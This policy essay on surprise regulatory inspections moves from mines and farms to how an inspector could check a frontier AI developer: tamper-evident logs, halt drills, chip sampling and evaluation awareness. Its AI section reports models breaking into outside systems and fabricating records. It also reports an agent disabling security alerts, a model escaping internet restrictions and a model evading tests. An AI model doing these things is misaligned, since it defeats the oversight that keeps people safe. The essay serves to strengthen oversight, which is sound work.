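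Hume's point applies more strongly the harder it is to leave the industry. A chemical company that builds a chlorine plant instead of a paint factory has made a real choice. The pawnbroker in *Biswell* could have stopped selling guns and kept the rest of his business. A lobsterman who owes money on his boat and knows no other work is closer to Hume's passenger, especially if he bought the boat before the government required trackers. The workers whose lockers an inspector opens never applied for a licence.

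Even a free choice to enter a licensed trade doesn't show that the licence's conditions are fair. If a state required chlorine dealers to open their diaries to inspectors, most people would object that it had no good reason to read them, even if the dealers had freely chosen the trade. The condition therefore needs its own justification. Courts reason similarly when they refuse to let a licence excuse an unreasonable search.

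Choosing the trade gives the owner fair warning that she may be inspected. She can keep her private papers at home, budget for the interruptions and train someone to meet the inspector. These preparations make a justified inspection easier to bear, but the justification has to be the need to protect the people at risk.

### Suspicion and arbitrary power

Owners with clean records often complain that an inspection treats them as suspects. Whether it does depends on how officials chose the site. Students don't usually take offence at an exam invigilator, because she watches everybody, but they would if she followed one student around the room.

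Harcourt and Meares (2011), in *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, discuss "targeting harm", an idea they credit to the legal scholar Sherry Colb. Someone whom the police single out by mistake suffers this harm in addition to losing time and privacy, while a driver stopped because he was thirteenth in line loses only time and privacy.

Withholding notice expresses some distrust, since it assumes that people might tidy up before an inspector arrives. But if every site gets the same treatment, the distrust is of people in general, which seems easier to accept. Evidence from mines and drug factories suggests that this distrust is often justified.

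The objection about arbitrary power is more serious, because the harm can begin before any inspector arrives. Suppose an inspector may visit any restaurant on any day and stay as long as he likes. Owners then have a reason to flatter him, feed him for free and avoid criticising his agency in the local paper. This is true even if he is honest, because they can't be sure that he is or that his successor will be. A regulator can remove most of this power by having someone else choose the site and the date under a fixed rule.

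### Equal exposure

Random selection leaves inspectors no discretion over whom to inspect. Harcourt and Meares argue that courts should treat the randomised checkpoint as the model of a reasonable search, though most judges regard checkpoints with suspicion. Because chance determines which cars are stopped, an officer needs no particular reason to stop a car and can't single one out for a bad reason.

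They cite considerable evidence that officers who are free to choose whom to search often choose badly. In Illinois in 2008, police were about 2.5 times as likely to carry out consent searches on minority drivers as on white drivers. They found contraband in 24.4 percent of searches of white drivers and 15.1 percent of searches of minority drivers, which suggests they searched minority drivers on weaker grounds. Inspectors choosing among businesses could be biased in the same way, or could favour an owner who gave money to the right politician.

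Harcourt and Meares want officials to choose whom to search at random, but only among people who all meet some minimum level of suspicion, measured as the probability of wrongdoing. In 1998 police in Indianapolis stopped 1,161 vehicles at six roadblocks and made 55 arrests for drugs, or 4.7 percent of stops. The courts ended the programme because the police had no individual suspicion of any driver. Harcourt and Meares reply that there was a 4.7 percent suspicion of every driver, and that the courts should have asked whether this was enough to justify the stops.

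They don't say what the minimum should be, but they suggest it could be lower for serious crimes, which makes their argument more useful for inspections of hazardous sites. For these inspections, the relevant probability is that of a dangerous fault, not of a disaster. If a plant could poison a town, a 1 percent chance that it has disabled its gas alarm seems a better reason to inspect it than a 4.7 percent chance that a driver has drugs is to stop the driver.

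Random selection is only as fair as the list officials draw from. Harcourt and Meares concede that if police put all their roadblocks in African American neighbourhoods, the arrests will be as skewed as before. A regulator that drew lots among small family firms and left out large companies with good lawyers would have the same problem. Giving more hazardous sites a higher chance of inspection is easier to defend, since a site with more chlorine exposes its neighbours to more risk.

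Firms with the same chance of inspection can also end up with very different burdens. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 5 percent chance of a visit every year for 20 years. The average firm gets one visit, but about 360 firms get none and about 75 get three or more. Paying firms for their lost time when they pass would make this fairer. Harcourt and Meares propose compensating innocent people searched at a checkpoint that finds too little crime, although they worry that some people might go there for the money. Firms would find it hard to seek out inspections for the money if they didn't know the date.

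But an inspection that treats everyone equally can still be excessive. If police searched every home in a city each year for stolen goods, they would single out no one, yet the searches would be intolerable. Justice O'Connor, dissenting in 1995 from a decision that allowed random drug tests of school athletes, wrote that "protection of privacy, not evenhandedness" was the touchstone of the Fourth Amendment. A search based on suspicion usually affects one person, who could generally have avoided it by obeying the law, whereas obeying the law does not spare anyone from a general search.

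Harcourt and Meares accept this, so they require a minimum level of suspicion as well as random selection. Random selection is a good answer to complaints about stigma and bias, but it isn't evidence that a search is worth making.

### Checks on everyone and checks on a few

Primus (2011), in *Disentangling Administrative Searches*, argues that American courts have confused two kinds of search. A dragnet covers everyone in a place or activity, such as every home in a district, or a fixed share of them, such as every third car on a road. In what she calls a special subpopulation search, officials pick out individuals from a group that courts consider to have weaker privacy rights, such as school students, government employees and people on probation.

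Each kind of search originally had its own safeguard. In a dragnet, officials needed no suspicion, but a warrant or a detailed law had to limit their choice of whom to search. Searches based on suspicion also had to be inadequate for the purpose, and the public interest had to outweigh the intrusion. Housing inspections, for instance, intruded little, because inspectors went into basements to look at pipes and did not read diaries in bedrooms. With students or probationers, officials could choose whom to search, but they had to give a reason for suspecting that person, which could be weaker than probable cause.

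According to Primus, the Supreme Court gradually put both kinds of search into one legal category, then weakened the safeguards for each kind because they didn't suit the other. Limits on officials' discretion made no sense for a teacher who suspected one student, and requiring individual suspicion made no sense at a checkpoint. By 2006 the Court had allowed officials to search people on parole without any suspicion.

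A dragnet burdens many innocent people who have full privacy rights, without accusing any of them. Primus notes that searches of people on probation or parole are more likely to carry a stigma, and that they affect people who are already marginalized.

Her distinction shows why the junkyard search in *Burger* was unfair. The police needed no suspicion, as in a dragnet, but they could also choose the yard, as in a targeted search. A fairer rule would let officials inspect without a reason only if they don't choose the site.

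Someone also has to decide which trades should be subject to suspicionless inspection. *Policing as Administration* argues that police should have to consult the public, through formal rulemaking or a similar democratic process, before they adopt policies for searching groups of largely innocent people. Safety regulators could do the same before they start inspecting a new trade, so that owners could object to the rule before it was enforced.

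### Does inspection destroy trust?

Some critics accept that inspections are fair in principle but think they backfire, because people who feel distrusted may stop doing more than the rules require. This is a claim about behaviour, so researchers can test it.

In "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested how people respond to being controlled. They paired students for a game in which one player received 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, who got two points for each one given. Before the gift, the recipient could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum. When the recipient could impose a minimum of 5 points, givers gave an average of 25.1 if left free and 12.2 if the recipient imposed it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. Most of those who gave less under control saw it as a sign of distrust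 and a limit on their freedom.

In another version, the rules, not the recipient, set the minimum at 10. Givers gave more than when the recipient had chosen to impose the same minimum. They seem to have resented the other player's decision more than the limit itself. If mine operators react the same way, they should resent inspections less when the law requires them at every mine than when an inspector chooses to make them.

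The game also differs from an inspection because a gift is generous, while a mine operator who limits methane is doing what the law and the miners' safety require. Control lowered the average gift but ruled out the smallest ones. A regulator worried about disasters might accept that trade, because the worst site matters more than the average one.

*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) combined real inspections of 410 Australian nursing homes with interviews with their directors. Homes complied better after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But inspectors behaved more distrustfully towards homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so some of the difference may reflect which homes they distrusted in the first place.

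*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) compared styles of inspection in nursing homes. Compliance fell where inspectors stigmatised rule-breakers and rose where they practised reintegrative shaming, which means condemning the violation while continuing to respect the person. Tolerant and understanding inspectors got results between the two, so leniency doesn't seem to explain the improvement. But reintegrative shaming had no effect where the home and the inspection team had no existing link, which could be a drawback of sending a stranger on a surprise visit.

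The likelihood of detection also seems to affect compliance. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of nursing homes. They found some support for the idea that managers comply better if they expect inspectors to notice violations, but none for the idea that more certain or more severe punishment improves compliance. The punishments nursing homes faced varied little, though, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of large fines.

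None of these nursing-home studies compared inspected homes with uninspected ones, so they can't show that trust can replace inspection. They do suggest that inspectors who arrive without warning should be polite.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill made a broader criticism of what others have called audit culture. She argued that constant demands for accountability can distort the work they are meant to improve. Professionals spend their time meeting targets and filling in forms, and people may write less honestly when they know others will check everything they write. She called for "intelligent accountability", which leaves institutions some room to govern themselves and relies on judgment by people who understand the work.

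The Indian drug plant that kept flawless records of samples that didn't exist is an extreme example of O'Neill's concern, but it is a better argument against relying on paperwork than against surprise inspections. An inspector who tests a methane monitor herself needs fewer forms from the mine. O'Neill's criticism applies more to a regulator that makes unannounced visits only to count certificates.

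In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose combining trust with enforcement through a pyramid of responses. The regulator begins with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the firm doesn't cooperate, and can finally revoke its licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the bottom, partly because firms know they could lose their licences.

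The pyramid works less well for disasters, because the first abuse of trust may destroy a town. A regulator also has to inspect a firm to know whether it has abused that trust. The regulator can be patient with a manager who admits a mistake and promises to fix it, but it should still test the alarm.

### A proportionality test

These arguments suggest five conditions for a fair inspection:

- **Severity.** The harm that the inspection could prevent, allowing for how likely it is, must outweigh the intrusion.
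- **Necessity.** Inspecting only on suspicion must be inadequate. If the visit is unannounced, an announced one must also be inadequate.
- **Least intrusive means.** Officials must use the method that disturbs people least among those that would work.
- **Limited discretion.** A published rule must govern which sites inspectors visit and what they may examine.
- **Remedy.** The owner must be able to get a quick ruling on an abusive visit, and compensation for any damage.

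An underground coal mine is an easy case. A harder one would be a farmer who keeps 30 tonnes of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, about as much as exploded in West, Texas, in a barn 50 metres from his family's house and 200 metres from a village school.

| | Coal mine | Farmer's barn |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Methane can kill dozens of miners | An explosion could kill the family and children at the school |
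| **Necessity: no suspicion** | Yes: outsiders can't see the ventilation | Yes: neighbours can't see how he stores it, and he may not know the danger |
| **Necessity: surprise** | Yes: miners can rehang a curtain in minutes | Unclear: a wooden storage bin takes weeks to replace, but a fuel can takes seconds to move |
| **Least intrusive means** | Inspect the workings and safety records, not private belongings | Inspect the barn, not the house |
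| **Limited discretion** | The law sets a minimum number of visits | Possible, if a rule covers every farm with that much fertiliser |
| **Remedy** | The operator can contest citations before an independent commission | He would need a quick way to object, and payment for work lost at harvest |

The barn meets the conditions for an announced inspection without suspicion, because the farmer exposes the school to a grave risk and his clean record is weak evidence that he stores the fertiliser safely. If he inherited the land, he may have had little choice about farming. The inspector should then be more considerate towards him, but the children are still owed a check.

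Unannounced inspections of farms are harder to justify than announced ones, because they bring officials close to a family's home without warning. They may be unnecessary if most of the danger comes from the building where the fertiliser is stored. The government might also avoid the need for them by limiting how much fertiliser a farm may store, or by requiring a blend that is harder to detonate. Either rule would probably intrude less than repeated surprise visits, though it could cost the farmer more.

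If neither rule is practical, the regulator could test whether surprise is necessary by announcing its visits to some randomly chosen farms and visiting others without warning, inspecting only the barns in both groups. If inspectors found fuel next to the fertiliser in 10 percent of the barns they surprised and 1 percent of the others, farmers would probably be moving it before announced visits, and the case for surprise would be strong. If they found it equally often in both groups, the regulator should announce its visits.

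## What an inspector could check at an AI developer

Whether inspections of an AI company need to be unannounced depends, as on a farm, on how quickly staff could change the evidence. Most of that evidence is in computer records, which someone with the right password can alter in seconds. But those records can also show what the company did last month, whereas an inspector walking through a mine has to guess at past practice.

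The times in this table are rough guesses, for a company whose staff can edit their own records.

| Fact to check | Evidence | Time needed to alter it | Does surprise help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the model weights | Permission lists, access logs | Minutes to withdraw a permission | Yes, because staff could restore it after the visit |
| What the computers are running | Job lists, power readings, a count of the chips | Minutes to stop a job, weeks to move thousands of chips | Yes for jobs, no for chips |
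| Which unreleased models staff use | Usage records, the models loaded on internal servers | Minutes to unload a model, days to make the usage records agree | Yes |
| Whether safety tests ran as reported | Test logs, the saved model, a repeat of the test | Days to run a missing test | A little |
| Whether staff logged incidents | Monitoring alerts, staff messages, incident reports | Hours to write a missing report | Yes |
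| Whether shutdown and containment work | A drill | Hours to put the best engineers on standby | Yes, a great deal |

OpenAI has made public claims that an inspector could check. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company cut back "standing privileges", or permanent access rights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An inspector could take the list of people who can copy a model's weights, pick names at random and ask a manager why each person needs access.

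OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe. An inspector could point to a running job and ask to see its safety case.

Companies also track their own use of models. OpenAI has reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day, at the prices it charges outsiders, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile now uses more than $7,000. If a company told a regulator that 40 people were testing a new model and the usage records showed 300 accounts, the company would have to explain the difference.

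### Records that staff can't quietly rewrite

A company can keep its logs in a form that makes later changes visible. It needs a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, or fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The logging system fingerprints each entry together with the previous fingerprint:

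fingerprint n = H(entry n, fingerprint n − 1)

Editing entry 400 in a log of 1,000 changes fingerprints 400 to 1,000. If the company sends its latest fingerprint to the regulator every midnight, the regulator can't read the log from it, but if staff alter yesterday's entries, the log will no longer match that fingerprint. Whether an inspection is a surprise then matters only for entries made since midnight. Fuel factories' daily declarations to the IAEA work in a similar way.

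This protection makes tampering visible but not impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the same standard is right for AI hardware and compares it to the IAEA's approach.

In September 2026 OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of agents' work in write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. One reason to do this is the agents themselves, since OpenAI's audits have caught models fabricating records without telling the user, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported. Fingerprints can't help if an entry was false from the start or if the activity never reached the log, like the agent activity that METR found Anthropic's monitor could miss.

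### One visit, step by step

Take a hypothetical developer with 400 research jobs running on 20,000 chips, all in one data centre. The regulator draws the date at random and tells nobody. The visit might go like this:

1. At 10:00 two inspectors arrive at the office and two at the data centre. They ask for the permission list for the weights, the list of running jobs and the list of models on internal servers, and give the company 15 minutes to produce them.
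2. At 10:15 they fingerprint all three lists. If the company objects to a file, they seal it until someone neutral has ruled on the objection, as the Norwegian tax office did with Bernh Larsen's tape.
3. At 10:30 they draw 20 names, 20 jobs and 60 chips at random. Managers explain why the 20 people need access, and researchers produce the safety cases. The pair at the data centre check that the chips are running what the list says.
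4. At 12:00 they run a halt drill.
5. At 14:00 they draw 30 alerts from the last three months of the company's monitoring system and find out what staff did about each one.
6. At 16:00 they pick one saved version of a model for specialists to test the following week.
7. At 17:00 the company goes through their notes for trade secrets, and both sides sign a list of what the inspectors checked and found.

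The inspector starts with the evidence a developer could conceal fastest, so the lists come first and the saved model last. Fifteen minutes should be enough for an honest engineer to export three lists, but it is probably too short for anyone to change one of them and make the other records agree.

Inspectors can follow alerts forwards to find incidents that nobody reported, and they can also work backwards from reported incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI published accounts of six incidents and the dates it discovered them, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In the incident discovered on 9 August, an unreleased model had put unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its work. An inspector could count those summaries herself and compare the date of the first alert about them with the reported discovery date.

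An inspector should also ask about any period without alerts. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had applied the instruction to the monitoring system's notifications too.

### The halt drill

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It uses a system called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November. As Diario TI explains, every job gets an identification number when it starts. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that number. A halt order withdraws that authorisation, whichever model or machine the job is using. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the machines briefly store recent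 authorisations to cope with the volume of requests.

An inspector could test this claim in an afternoon. She picks a job at random from the list of running jobs and tells the engineer on duty to stop it. Nobody at the company knows beforehand that there will be a drill or which job she will pick. Using her own clock, she records when she gave the instruction, when Control Room received the order, and when the last output came from any machine working on the job. OpenAI's claim covers the time between Control Room receiving the order and the last output. If the halt destroys useful work, the regulator could pay for it.

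One successful visit is weak evidence that jobs stop reliably. If five randomly chosen jobs all stop within 35 seconds, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, calculated as for the chemical plant, is still 45 percent. After 12 such visits, with 60 successes and no failures, the bound falls to 5 percent.

A drill that begins with the halt order also leaves out the steps before the order, which may be the slowest part. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI said "the run did not stop automatically as expected", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about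 two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI had already set time limits for these steps in August. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security. It then expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore keep working for an hour and 35 seconds even if everyone met their targets.

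A better drill would therefore start earlier, with a harmless job that imitates a forbidden action, such as trying to open a file marked off limits. The inspector arranges the job and times every stage from that attempt to the last output. One senior manager has to know about the drill so that the company doesn't treat it as a real attack, but the people on duty should not know.

The drill leaves a record because Control Room marks the job as terminated and refuses its later requests, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). The inspector adds the job's number, the times, who gave the order and any output after the order. With 60 such records, a regulator could see whether halts take longer at night or for particular kinds of job.

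Even 60 successful drills would leave several things unknown. Control Room can stop only the jobs connected to it, and a drill can't detect a job that isn't on the system's list. OpenAI continually searches for machines running outside the system, and an inspector can compare the job list with her chip count. The research program around a halted model may also keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, so code the model has already written might still be running. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research computers, and the company hasn't published how long it takes to withdraw a model from the public. A drill on an ordinary job also can't show whether managers would halt their most expensive training run because of an ambiguous alert.

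OpenAI designed Control Room so that research models stop producing output if Control Room fails. An unannounced test of this could halt research across the whole company, so inspectors should schedule the test and run it on a small, separate group of machines.

Containment is harder to test in a day. OpenAI cuts its training clusters off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out. An inspector would probably learn more by reading the records of those attempts and checking that staff fixed the weaknesses found than by testing the containment herself for a few hours.

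### What the chips have been doing

If 1,000 of the 20,000 chips are working on an undeclared training run, the inspectors' sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If one undeclared copy of a model is running on eight chips, the chance is about 2 percent.

Inspectors also can't tell what a chip was doing last month by looking at what it is doing now. If the regulator makes one visit a year on a random day, it has a 92 percent chance of missing a 30-day training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit to deal with this. Chips would regularly save a snapshot of the model they were training and send its fingerprint to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later examine the logs of a random sample of chips.

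To check that a training log is genuine, inspectors could take two successive snapshots of the model and repeat the training steps between them, which should turn the first into the second. Both sides would have to trust the computers used for this, because the snapshots are copies of the company's most valuable secret.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", which resembles the ledgers kept at a nuclear plant. The hypothetical developer's chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that declared jobs used 14 million, the remaining 400,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million. As with plutonium, the same percentage error matters more at a bigger site. A developer ten times the size with the same percentage unexplained would have 4 million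 chip-hours unaccounted for, enough for two such runs.

One less intrusive method uses software to tell from a computer's power use and network traffic whether it is training AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95 percent accuracy in cooperative tests. This could help find AI work in an ordinary data centre, but it would help less at an AI developer, where nearly every chip is running AI and the inspector wants to know which model.

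### Repeating a safety test

Companies save many versions of a model during training, and inspectors should pick one at random to test. If they always tested the version on sale, a company could take care over that one and neglect the versions its own staff use.

She then has to check that the company has given her the right model, which Scher and Thiergart list among the main difficulties of testing another party's AI. If the company sent the regulator a fingerprint of each version when saving it, she can confirm that the file is the same one. This check can be announced in advance, since staff can't alter the saved version without changing its fingerprint.

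Suppose the company reported that this version broke a rule in 20 of 1,000 test runs, and the inspector repeats the test and finds 25 violations in 500 runs. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in several hundred tries. Either the tests differed or the report was wrong, and she would need the original questions, settings and grading method to tell which.

An inspector could also check whether safety reviews happened on time. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff. If usage records show employees working with a model a week before its review, the inspector has found a violation without running any tests.

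### When the model recognises the test

A surprise visit stops the company from preparing, but the model may still detect the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

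The worst case is a model that never misbehaves when it suspects a test, much as Volkswagen's cars ran clean when they detected one. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 4 percent of real tasks and suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs. Testers would see misbehaviour in 0.16 percent of their runs. By the rule of three, they would need about 1,900 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 75 if the model never suspected a test. AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour.

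A study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found nearly the opposite. They tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in real programming work. Infobae reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and 5 to 24 percent of real ones. All six did worse in the test than in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

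The models seem to have done badly partly because they misidentified the test's purpose. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, and 23 percent of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test cases and real cases matched only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

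Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges. An inspector therefore can't correct for it by assuming that the true result is worse.

More realistic tests help for a while. But OpenAI has found that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistencies, so a setting that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. A model can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations as a test if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

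An inspector can avoid much of this problem by drawing a random sample from the logs of real work. The model finished that work before anyone chose it for inspection, so neither the company nor the model had any warning. This is like testing the Volkswagens on ordinary roads. However, dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in the sample. Customers' logs also contain private information, so logs of the company's own internal work would be a better place to start.

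The logs also have to remain informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For example, researchers usually measure evaluation awareness, or how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, by reading the model's written reasoning. A lower rate in a future model could mean that the model notices fewer tests or that it has stopped writing down its suspicions.

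### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods of overseeing AI hardware. On its scale, "near-term" means a method needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" means a method is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Method | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | It takes a lot of labour |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Each company sees only its own machines |
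| Recognising AI training when the operator may be hiding it | Near-term | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate evasion |
| Training records that inspectors can replay | Requires R&D | Researchers haven't yet made it both secure and efficient |
| Metering built into chips | Requires R&D | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more for wide use |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative | No prototype exists |

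*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade whole audits instead of single methods. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's own statements. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, would give auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole company.

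A level 4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company. It would include short-notice inspections of buildings, cryptographic checks on hardware, destructive testing of sample chips, and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues think neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet, technically or organisationally.

Surprise visits can begin before the rest of level 4 is in place. An inspector can already count chips, copy a permission list and time a halt, though she can't conclude from a good result that nobody has deceived her. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras don't need chips that report their own location.

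A national regulator also has an easier job than the one described in the verification papers, which mostly deal with governments determined to hide a violation from other governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks for that purpose. Three use technology: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work.

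Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An AI company's staff can change jobs and have less to fear than a dissident in a dictatorship, so a regulator should use these methods. Inspectors could speak privately for ten minutes with a few engineers picked at random, which would also make it harder for the company to tell who had raised a concern.

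### What a visit would miss

The hypothetical developer keeps all its chips in one building, but real developers also rent computers from cloud companies, sometimes in countries where the regulator has no right to enter. One advantage for inspectors is that the cloud company keeps billing records the developer can't edit. But Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work together on one training run. Inspectors would then have to compare records from all of them to see the whole run.

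Copied weights are a more basic problem. A plant's accounts can show that plutonium was removed because the plant has less of it afterward, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Access logs may show the copying if it happened on a system the company monitors, but an inventory of the building can't rule out a copy elsewhere. For the same reason, an inspector can confirm that a company deleted a model from a particular server but not that it deleted every copy.

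Few people have the skills for this work, and a regulator would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. A one-day visit would be too short for a test like METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring system. An inspector who can't read a training log could also miss a warning sign, as inspectors did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations combine their expertise. They also want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, which would protect auditors' independence but make experts even harder to find.

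Inspectors also bring a security risk, because anyone who knows which employees can copy the weights and how the alarms work is a target for bribery or hacking. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose models, data and code. The risk is smaller if inspectors never handle the weights. They can work at the company's terminals, under managed access, and leave with fingerprints and signed notes but no files. If they must see something especially sensitive, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to only part of the team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

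In a drill to test whether an AI company can halt its work, the company's own engineer should enter the command. If the regulator had its own stop switch, a hostile government might try to steal it. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules.

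## What AI laws and proposals allow inspectors to do

No AI law yet gives a regulator all the authority it would need for a surprise visit like the hypothetical one to the developer with 20,000 chips. The European Union comes closest, but its clearest power to inspect without warning covers products such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. The three American states with frontier AI laws give officials no power to enter an AI company. Of the three main bills in Congress, two rely on private verifiers and one would put government evaluators inside the companies.

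### Laws already passed

| Law | Who checks? | What triggers a check? | Notice | Access | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | The EU's AI Office, or experts it appoints | Inadequate answers from the company, or concern about a systemic risk | A written request with a deadline | Documents, then the model, including source code | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
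| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | National authorities | No suspicion needed | None needed | Premises, documents, training data and sometimes source code | Penalties under national law |
| **California, SB 53** | No inspector | None | None | Only what the company publishes or reports | Up to $1 million for failing to publish or report |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | No inspector | None | None | Only what the company publishes or reports | Up to $1 million for failing to publish or report, and $3 million for repeat violations |
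| **Illinois, SB 315** | An auditor the company hires | A yearly deadline | The company arranges the audit | What the auditor needs to judge compliance | The state can act against the company but can't send its own inspectors |

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Officials can ask for access through a remote connection or other technical means.

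The request must give reasons and set a deadline, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The company therefore knows what officials want to see before they see it. Neither article lets officials enter an office or a data centre.

This hardly matters for a saved model whose fingerprint the regulator already holds. But within minutes of reading the letter, staff could withdraw an improper permission to copy the weights.

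The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million for refusing access.

Different rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used to recruit staff, grade students or decide who gets a loan. The AI Act puts these systems under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. Under Article 14 of that regulation, national authorities must have the power to carry out unannounced on-site inspections and to enter business premises, though a country may require them to ask a court first. Authorities can inspect without suspecting a violation, and they choose what to check based on risk, considering the hazard, the firm's record and any complaints.

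A firm that sells software for sorting CVs could therefore get a surprise visit, but the far more powerful model inside that software would not be grounds for one to its developer. This is strange if the purpose is to prevent disasters, but it makes more sense as product law, under which inspectors take goods such as toasters off the shelf and test them. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an incident like the one at OpenAI, which began with models in internal testing.

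Article 75 may offer a way around the gap. When one company builds both a model and the system that runs on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office has the same powers over the system as a national authority. Those powers appear to include unannounced inspections. But officials could inspect only to check the system's compliance, and they have no right to enter an office in San Francisco.

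The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until December 2027 or August 2028. It also proposed making the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. Neither change would add a power to inspect general-purpose models on site.

### What the American states require

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, documents explaining how they manage severe risks. California, New York and Illinois follow this approach, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their laws around safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting.

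California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Neither law provides for inspections, although a published framework would give inspectors something definite to check.

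The inspection probability in the deterrence condition is zero under these two laws. Violations could still be discovered, because California also protects employees who report serious dangers. A tip could lead to an investigation, in which the attorney general would have to use ordinary legal powers such as subpoenas. But this depends on an employee noticing the violation and being willing to report it.

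Illinois's yearly audits should find some violations that no employee reports. However, the company hires the auditor, and both know roughly when the audit will take place.

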